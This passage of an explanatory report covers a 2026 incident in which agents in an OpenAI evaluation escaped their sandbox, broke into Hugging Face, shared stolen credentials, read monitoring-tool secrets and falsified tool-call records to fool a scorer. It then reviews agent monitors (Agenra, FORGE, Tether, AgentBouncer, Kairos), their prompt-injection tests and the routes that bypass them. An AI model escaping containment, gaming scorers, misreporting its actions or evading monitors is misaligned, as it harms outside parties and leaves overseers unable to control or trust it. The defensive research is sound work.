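| 10 | an agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' exposed credentials and shares them with the others |
| 11–13 | agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether its own data was affected |
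| 19 | a monitoring alert leads OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its part in public |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

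The failure of the internet boundary was much worse because the agents were not kept apart. When one agent found a credential or a working method, hundreds of others could use it. METR believes the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. To get results that would help the others, some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks.

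The attack did not improve the agents' test scores. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. METR says the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's technical report presents the attack as a search for solutions. However, the report's summary also describes agents that kept working on the break-in days after they had the answer.

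METR's figures are estimates. Three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for most of the reading. It made errors that they did not catch for some time.

OpenAI learned of the break-in late and somewhat by accident. The alert on July 19 came from the agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems, which was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. That day, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the security monitoring tool that was supposed to detect them.

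### Independent controls

OpenAI concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust", and that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls, so that an attacker would have to defeat all of them. OpenAI wants this for prevention, detection and mitigation. It also wants extra protection for the controls themselves, because agents may attack them.

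The July environment had several layers, including the container, the virtual machine around it and the outbound network controls. The network controls were otherwise sound, but they made an exception for the package service, so they could be no more secure than that service. As with Codex's 2025 flaw, judging the environment by its number of layers would have overstated its security.

A second control on the package service's own connections would have been more independent. It could have limited the service to the few public collections it needed to download from, whatever the agents made it request. That would probably have stopped the direct route to Hugging Face, but it would not have been a complete fix, because a public collection can also accept uploads, as the package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI shows.

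OpenAI also warns against establishing a security guarantee once and then relying on it. Several unrelated changes over a few days can open an unintended gap, and agents may find it quickly.

### Changes to the network and the sandbox

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and at first denied all outbound connections from the research containers. It then removed Artifactory from that environment. Under the longer-term rules, high-risk workloads may have neither direct nor "transitive" internet access, meaning access through another system. The July policy had blocked the direct connection but left the route through the package service open. The new rule is harder to enforce because someone has to know what every reachable service can itself connect to.

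OpenAI is also using network gateways and separate firewalls to restrict outbound traffic to approved destinations. Further controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. On July 19, agents had used stolen credentials to create new connections between OpenAI's cloud systems and the public internet.

The one remaining exception is a cached internet service, which high-risk workloads may use when a specific workflow needs it. A cache that only returns stored pages is easier to analyse than a package manager, and OpenAI allows other workloads to fetch live pages only case by case. But the cache still carries permitted traffic, so it is part of the boundary, as Artifactory was. Agents had already misused an earlier cache in May. OpenAI's report on a coding evaluation in August 2026 describes a similar problem, in which blocking one network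 route left another permission usable.

OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Two separate layers restrict network access, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster, so the cluster's restrictions should still apply to an agent that breaks out of its sandbox. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that remain reachable, so that none of them offers a less protected way around the boundary.

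### Changes to testing and monitoring

OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service. OpenAI is now building tools that use its own models to regularly attack the research environment, including its supporting services and configuration. This should catch more flaws than occasional tests of single components would. Anderson's objection to testing by attack still applies, because a more capable model may find flaws that the testing model missed.

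Before July, OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That test favours the current monitors, because OpenAI had revised and expanded its monitoring in light of the incident.

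The new rule for responding to alerts may matter more. On June 27, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Now, for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule depends on somebody responding to the alert, and OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation if nobody does.

Monitors also need accurate records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had made the record show one tool call while a different one ran. All of these cases were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because the altered outputs were in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. METR adds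 that agents had to take visible steps to set up the deception and often discussed it openly in their reasoning. A monitor that read the whole transcript therefore had a good chance of detecting it, but one that looked only at later tool calls could have reviewed actions that never happened.

OpenAI also tested some safeguards it had left out of the evaluations. In preliminary experiments, the harness and system prompt from its Codex product reduced the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier level. Codex's Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Both results suggest that OpenAI could have added a reviewer without spoiling the test, provided the reviewer blocked only actions outside the exercise. But with tens of thousands of agents running, even a much lower tendency to attack could still lead to frequent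 attacks.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, after a state investigation that included a subpoena to the company. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It argues that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored obvious signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped the sandbox.

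According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the complaint goes beyond Hugging Face. It alleges that OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, that the company withheld details of those incidents, and that it deceived the public about its safeguards. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and the return of money that people and organisations lost. Bonta also wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

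OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Other companies' models, including Anthropic's, also entered outside systems during tests. That is only a partial defence, since a risk the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee.

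OpenAI can argue that it could not have foreseen the flaws the agents used in July, because they were previously unknown and it had fixed the ones it knew about. The state has the stronger argument about the route. The package service had already let agents out in May, so OpenAI could see that it might happen again without predicting the particular flaw. By July 5, responders also knew that someone had taken administrator control of the service. Different people at OpenAI knew different parts of this, so the case may depend partly on what the company as a whole should have known.

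## Research monitors: proving the decision and moving the enforcement

Vendors mostly repaired these gaps one at a time, but in 2026 several research groups designed monitors meant to close a whole class of them. Agenra and FORGE make the decision more reliable by proving properties of the policy engine and tracking where data came from. AgentBouncer and Kairos move the check closer to the effect, placing it at the operating system's interface or the edge of a virtual machine. Tether combines a proved policy with system-call tracing.

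### Permissions that run out

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an agent that must send the public fields of a private report to Alice. It has to look up her address and may send only one message. A rule that allows or denies the mail tool can't express these requirements, because whether a message should be allowed depends on earlier calls.

The application uses Agenra's policy language to set four conditions for the send. The message body must come from a tool called Sanitize, which keeps only approved fields, and it must carry the label Public. The recipient must be the address that a designated directory lookup returned. The user's permissions and a separate ceiling set by the application must each allow one more send.

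The agent refers to each stored result by a handle, and the monitor fetches the value itself. The agent therefore cannot claim to be sending the summary while passing the raw report. A core program written in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs, tests the call against the conditions and deducts one send from both lists. Python code then runs the mail tool. A failed send still counts, because the message may have gone out anyway.

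Limits of this kind make policies hard to edit, because widening a permission can block a legitimate task as well as allow a forbidden one. Suppose an agent has a single-use permission to delete file B, followed by a single-use permission to delete file A, and its task is to delete A and then B. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up, because Agenra counts each call against the first permission that fits. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can't delete B but can delete A a second time, which the original policy didn't allow.

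Agenra checks whether an edit preserves every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed. Raising a quota does, because the new policy never runs out before the old one, however many calls the agent makes. Let *o*(*i*) be the uses left in permission *i* under the old policy and *n*(*i*) the uses left under the new one, so that *n*(*i*) ≥ *o*(*i*) at the start. When the old policy counts a call against permission *j*, the new policy counts it against some permission *k* that is no later in the list. If *k* = *j*, both counts fall by one and the inequality still holds. If *k* comes earlier, the old policy skipped it because it was used up, so *o*(*k*) = 0, and *n*(*k*) cannot fall below that.

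This guarantee does not cover whether the new policy is safe. For example, raising the report's send quota from one to two passes the check, and the agent can then send the report twice.

Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 edits to test the method. It certified all 21 that preserved every workflow and none of the 30 that broke one. They do not claim that these edits are typical of real maintenance. They also certified a real change, in which the open-source app builder Dyad raised a free-message quota from five to ten. Their model omits Dyad's refunds for failed messages and its quota resets over time, so the result covers only successful messages within one period.

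### What Agenra's proofs leave to other code

The Lean core handles only part of a tool call, and the guarantee for the whole call depends on the code around it.

| Step | Basis for relying on it |
|---|---|
| Python translates the written policy for Lean | trust |
| Python replaces handles with identifiers and passes the call to Lean | trust |
| Lean allocates permissions, checks the call and deducts quotas | proofs about selected functions |
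| Python runs the operation that Lean checked, with the same arguments | trust |
| the tool has only the effects its developer declared | trust |

An error in the first two steps would make Lean check the wrong policy or the wrong call, much as other harnesses checked the wrong call when they misread a shell command. An error in the fourth would leave a correct denial unenforced. Shivakumar and colleagues warn that this could happen, for example, if an agent framework logs the rejection as an error and runs the tool anyway. They also registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it had, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion.

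The proofs also assume that the monitor handles one call at a time, which a lock in the Python code enforces. Under the threat model, an attacker can plant instructions in documents and tool results, and the agent can deliberately propose forbidden calls. The model assumes that the agent cannot run arbitrary Python in the monitor's process, where nothing would isolate the policy from the agent's code.

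Trials with live agents show that the proofs matter little when the policy omits a rule. The researchers tested two open models, Qwen and Hermes, with Agenra, with a guard they had written by hand, and with no guard. Under fixed attacks, Qwen sent the raw report in 15 of 20 unguarded runs and Hermes in one. With either guard, neither model sent it. In every setup, both models completed all five clean tasks, but under attack Qwen completed only five of 20 tasks and Hermes ten. In separate trials on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded against Claude models even without a guard, so those trials could not show a benefit from adding one.

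The policy in these trials did not yet require the message body to come from Sanitize. When the researchers replayed the agents' recorded calls, Agenra would have allowed five that sent text from another source. The handwritten guard rejected all five. Adding the requirement stops those calls, but an agent could still pass an attacker's text through Sanitize and send the result unless another rule restricts Sanitize's input.

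The Lean checks add little time. A workflow of three to five calls took about 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds, compared with 0.8 to 1.5 milliseconds for a version written entirely in Python, plus 22 milliseconds to register each task. Certifying an edit took about a tenth of a second. When Agenra cannot certify an edit, it can search through possible workflows instead, but the search time grows quickly. For the report task, extending the search from six events to eight increased the time from under a second to more than two and a half minutes.

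### A decision that depends on where data came from

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that records which events may have influenced which others, whereas Agenra labels individual values. FORGE's policies are written in Datalog, a language whose rules derive new facts from known ones and whose evaluation always finishes.

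In the example, an agent has to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary, but the document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address. Each event in the record can have two labels. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and it carries a secret if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that carries one. The policy denies any email that has both labels and is addressed to an outside recipient.

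| Event | What happens | Tainted | Carries a secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | a system message configures the agent | no | no |
| v1 | the user asks for the summary | no | no |
| v2 | the agent asks to read the vendor's document | no | no |
| v3 | the file system returns it, with the planted instruction | yes | no |
| v4 | the agent asks to read an internal file | yes | no |
| v5 | the file system returns the sensitive contents | yes | yes |
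| v6 | the agent tries to email an outside address | yes | yes |

Before v6 takes effect, FORGE gathers the events that led to it. The taint reaches v6 from v3 and the secret from v5, so the rules derive a denial and FORGE blocks the email. If the agent had read only the vendor's document, this rule would have allowed a call to the same mail tool with the same arguments.

FORGE assumes that each model response depends on every message the model received, because it doesn't trace what happens inside the model. Once the conversation contains both documents, the rule therefore blocks every later email to an outsider, even one that uses neither document. If a link between events is missing, however, the policy may allow an email that it would otherwise have denied.

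In a small test of this situation with GPT-4.1-mini, an instruction not to leak data did not stop any of the five attacks. FORGE stopped all five and let the agent complete all five harmless tasks. The average time rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1, depending on the policy.

A larger test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, Slack and office tasks and plants hostile instructions in tool results. The GPT-4o agent attempted 97 harmless tasks and faced 949 attacks in each of five rounds. All the configurations below repeated the user's request after each set of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

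| Added defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| a model selects the tools the task needs | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, with a strict policy from an earlier system | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, with a policy on the source of each argument | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The strict policy blocks all consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted content. The last policy instead checks whether the user requested the effect and where its target came from, which nearly doubles the number of completed tasks. Its completion rate is still 21 percentage points lower than with no added defence. The much simpler tool filter reduces the rate by about half as much but lets through a few more attacks. FORGE's average run took 7.7 seconds with the last policy and 5.9 without it.

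FORGE did better when the rules were business policies that the agent tended to forget. On τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, because the agent could see from a denial which rule it had broken. Mean run time rose by less than 7% and mean cost by less than 4%. In a medical research system with several agents, FORGE eliminated 40 unapproved database queries over 15 runs without lowering accuracy, and added about eight seconds to a one-minute run.

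The guarantee depends on the policy being correct. Palumbo and colleagues can use a model to translate written requirements into Datalog, but the translation isn't guaranteed to be correct, so someone has to check it. They also assume that attackers cannot tamper with the monitor or the code that records events.

### The same policy over a general shell

Agenra and FORGE rely on a developer's description of what each tool does. A rule can refer to a mail tool's recipient and body, but a shell command does not list all the files and connections it will use.

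*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command on a temporary copy of the file system instead of predicting its effects from the text. It records the command's system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system) and holds its network requests at a proxy. From the record, it infers actions such as "copy this file" or "upload that one". It checks these actions against a policy written in Lean, then applies or discards the changes.

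Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because the copy operation transferred the inventory's label to the report.

The researchers proved seven properties of their policy, including that secret data never leaves the machine. The proofs concern the inferred actions, so they hold for what the computer actually does only if the inference is correct. A model instructed to get past Tether succeeded in 40% of tasks against an early version, partly because Tether did not track hard links, which give one file several names. After two rounds of repairs, the model succeeded in none.

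On recordings from two coding benchmarks, Tether caught all 344 attacks in scope and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. On the same recordings, Claude Code's auto mode caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave auto mode the policy as text, it wrongly blocked only 3.5% but caught only 89.2%. These were replays, so they do not measure how many tasks an agent would have completed under Tether. Tracing slowed the experiments, and the researchers suggest a faster method.

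The perfect score covers only in-scope cases, which exclude runs with background processes or databases, which Tether cannot yet follow, and attacks that depend on meaning, such as harmful code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by running it on benchmark traces, so a policy written for an unfamiliar project would probably do worse.

### Checking system calls while a tool runs

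Tether lets a command run on a copy and judges the result. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) stops individual system calls before the operating system carries them out, so a harmful tool can still do its legitimate work while its harmful actions are blocked.

One test attack uses a tool that validates a code change as described but also deletes a file that holds the system's group passwords. Neither the tool call nor its output reveals the deletion. An earlier system, AgentSentinel, detected the deletion and ended the program, but the file was already gone. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the agent finished its task.

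A single coding task produces about 28,000 system calls and network requests that need a decision. A model could not review them all, since that would take more than 25 hours and cost about $13. AgentBouncer therefore divides the work:

- A fixed profile of 60 rules allows routine access, such as reading shared program libraries. It settles 96.7% of requests.
- A cache reuses the model's earlier decisions from the same run and settles 3.3%.
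- The model, which the researchers call the arbiter, judges what remains, on average fewer than eight requests per task.

The arbiter checks whether an access is safe and whether the task needs it. It refuses any unsafe access, however useful, and requires more certainty that an access is safe when the need for it is less obvious. The same request can therefore be allowed for one task and refused for another. For example, the arbiter accepts adding a line to the user's shell settings if the task is to change those settings, but not if the task is to update a README.

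AgentBouncer treats network requests separately, because a system call shows little more than a numeric address and the content is usually encrypted. It forces outside connections through a proxy, which decrypts web requests so that the arbiter can read the address and the contents.

Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with real bug-fixing tasks. They created 340 attacks by delivering each goal in four ways: through the prompt, a malicious tool, a script already on the machine, and the project's own code. The harmless runs covered 85 tasks.

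| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Harmless tool calls that failed because of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.4% | 71.5% | – |
| AgentSpec, fixed rules on tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| Llama Guard on the first prompt | 84.1% | 75.3% | – |
| Llama Guard on each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| Drift, which compares calls with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% | 1.0% |
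| AgentSentinel, which reacts after an event | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |

With only 85 tasks, differences of a few points in task completion mean little. The differences in successful attacks are large, and they fit the explanation that defences which only read tool calls miss what happens inside them. AgentBouncer blocked at least one operation in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but most programs kept working. For example, a command that lists files shows a user's ID number when it cannot look up the name.

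A task that otherwise took about a minute took 47 seconds longer, and model fees rose by 38%. Without the arbiter, the fixed profile stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 8% of its tasks because it could not write to the project. The model therefore contributes by permitting legitimate work.

Most of the 36 successful attacks consisted of a step that doesn't look harmful on its own, such as reading a configuration file. Others exploited gaps in the arbiter's input, which shows that a program is writing to the shell settings file but not what it is writing. Five of 20 attacks on that file succeeded. The arbiter's input also includes the agent's explanation for each tool call, which Anthropic withholds from auto mode's classifier. Attacks that placed text in the user's task succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 7% for the others.

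### What a remembered approval can let through

AgentBouncer saves time by caching each decision and treating it as valid until the run ends. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against this kind of saving. If the arbiter allows a script to run and an attacker then rewrites the script, the cached decision will allow the new version too. Joos and Pradel reply that the rewritten script still has to request each harmful access. That limits the danger, provided neither the cache nor the profile already allows those accesses. Jing's gate avoids the problem by tying each approval to the file's contents.

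The arbiter can also extend an approval from one file to a whole directory, which helps when a test creates dozens of temporary files in the same place. In one run, however, the arbiter allowed a harmless search to read a file about the computer's processors and extended the approval to everything in `/sys`, a large directory of system information. A malicious tool later read a kernel setting there without review. The setting was not very sensitive, and in other runs the arbiter reviewed the same access and allowed it.

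Wrong decisions from the cache accounted for only two of the 36 successful attacks, but none of the test attacks was designed to exploit the cache. An attacker who knew about it could first have the agent do something harmless in the right folder and hope for a broad approval. A vendor could reduce this risk by limiting how far up the directory tree an approval can extend.

### Holding an effect until it would become irreversible

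AgentBouncer must decide whether to allow a system call before the call proceeds, even if the deciding evidence comes later. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sets up a project by following an online guide, which tells it to add a Git hook. Many projects use such hooks, so refusing would block ordinary work, but this one will later try to send out the user's private key.

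Kairos adds "defer" as a third answer alongside "release" and "refuse". The agent runs in a virtual machine, and its changes to the project go into a separate layer that only the agent can see. Kairos puts the hook in that layer and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits its work, the hook runs inside the virtual machine and tries to send the key, but the policy blocks it. Based on this evidence, a second model, called the oracle, discards the hook before it reaches the user's real project folder.

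How long Kairos can wait depends on the kind of effect.

| Effect | What Kairos does | When it must decide |
|---|---|---|
| changing or deleting a project file | makes the change in the separate layer | before merging that layer into the real folder |
| a web request that changes something elsewhere | holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply | before sending it |
| a web request that fetches content | pauses the agent, which needs the real reply | before sending it, so at once |
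| the agent's answer to the user | passes it on | never |

Later steps may build on a held effect, so Kairos has to settle them together. It must do so before any content based on a stand-in reply leaves the virtual machine, before another request that changes something outside it, and at the end of the task. If Kairos refuses an effect, it can discard the files, but the model has already processed the stand-in reply, so Kairos tells the agent that the effect did not happen.

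The policy first refuses anything that an explicit rule forbids. It then releases an effect if the values that control it, such as an address or a command, come from a trusted source and the destination is allowed to receive the data. It defers everything else. Kairos cannot follow a value through the model, so it compares text at the boundary. An address counts as trusted if it also appears in the user's task or another trusted source.

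Hempel and colleagues compared Kairos with several defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4.1. These included Progent, in which a model writes tool rules for each task, and CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan in advance.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
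| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

When Kairos refused everything it would otherwise have deferred, attack success hardly changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks. Most of the security therefore came from the fixed policy, while the oracle, like AgentBouncer's arbiter, recovered legitimate work that the policy would have blocked. FORGE's results on AgentDojo are not comparable, because that test used a different model and a different form of attack.

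Holding effects reduces task completion more on open-ended tasks. On a second benchmark, AgentDyn, Kairos lowered attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%, but tasks completed under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1% because agents often needed the result of something Kairos was holding. Against an attacker that rewrote its instructions after each failure, Kairos lowered attack success from 52.4% to 8.8%, compared with 7.7% under Progent. The figures for unguarded agents and for Progent in both comparisons come from the benchmarks' own publications, so the researchers did not run all the defences side by side.

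None of these tests used the virtual machine. The benchmarks have simulated tools, so the researchers wrote an adapter that passed each tool call to Kairos and declared which tools were reversible and which argument named the destination. The real boundary would supply only file operations and web requests, which make it harder to tell what an action is for. The results are good evidence that the policy and the oracle work when actions are clearly described, but they don't show how well Kairos would distinguish good effects from bad ones in deployment.

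The oracle increased token use by 17.7% on harmless runs and 33.6% under attack. In separate measurements, the real boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each web request. Both delays are negligible next to the time a model takes to respond.

### Routes the monitors assume closed

A reference monitor has to cover every route, and each of these systems meets that requirement only under certain conditions.

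| System | Where it checks | What must also hold |
|---|---|---|
| Agenra | calls to registered tools | tools have no undeclared effects |
| FORGE | tool calls in supported frameworks, and two Python web libraries | nothing acts by another route |
| Tether | system calls of a command in the foreground | the policy blocks whatever the trace misses |
| AgentBouncer | file, program, process and network requests from tools | local services do nothing harmful for the agent |
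| Kairos | the project folder and all network traffic | traffic to the model's provider is harmless |

Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE enforces its policy "by construction", but only if it intercepts every relevant action and records events faithfully. Their wrappers cover web requests made through two common libraries, including requests from inside a tool. Code that opens a raw network connection or uses the program's standard input and output bypasses the wrappers. For an agent limited to a few known tools, a developer can check that no such code exists. A coding agent with an unrestricted shell can write that code itself, which breaks the condition that FORGE intercepts every relevant action.

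Tether and AgentBouncer cover such a script because it still has to request files and connections from the operating system. Tether's list of exceptions shows how much work remains at this level. On Linux, data can move through the io_uring interface or shared memory without the usual read and write calls. Sistla and colleagues block both routes, and any other monitor that relies on those calls has to do the same.

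AgentBouncer allows all connections that stay on the machine, on the assumption that they cannot carry data out. This holds in the researchers' container, which had no outside services to reach. But their threat model also includes agents on a developer's own computer, where a local service may have its own access to files and the internet. The Docker flaws in Cursor and other agents involved such a service. On a developer's computer, AgentBouncer would also have to restrict local connections. It would need rules that stop tools from altering AgentBouncer itself, because it would not have the separate container that protected it in the tests.

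Kairos makes the strongest claim. Hempel and colleagues guarantee that every effect passes through the monitor, whatever the agent does, as long as the virtual machine has no other channels and the host is sound. But the monitor logs traffic to the model provider and lets it through without judging it, because the agent cannot work without that traffic. The researchers assume that the provider does not collude with an attacker. Cowork's data leak needed no collusion, because the attacker had an account with the same provider and Claude uploaded the files there. To prevent such a leak, Kairos would need a restriction like the one Anthropic added, which accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

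The guarantee also covers only when an effect is released, not whether it should be. An agent that encodes a secret before sending it can prevent the text comparison from recognising it. If the destination is trusted under the policy, Kairos could then release the secret without consulting the oracle. The researchers exclude deliberate disguise from their claims about authorisation, but not from their claims about confinement.

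Timing is another limit. Joos and Pradel note that code that runs only after the agent has finished, for example in an automated build, may look harmless when the agent writes it. Kairos can delay its decision longer than AgentBouncer can, but it must decide by the end of the task. If the agent in the example never commits its work, the hook never runs in the virtual machine, and the oracle must judge the hook without the evidence that made the right answer obvious.
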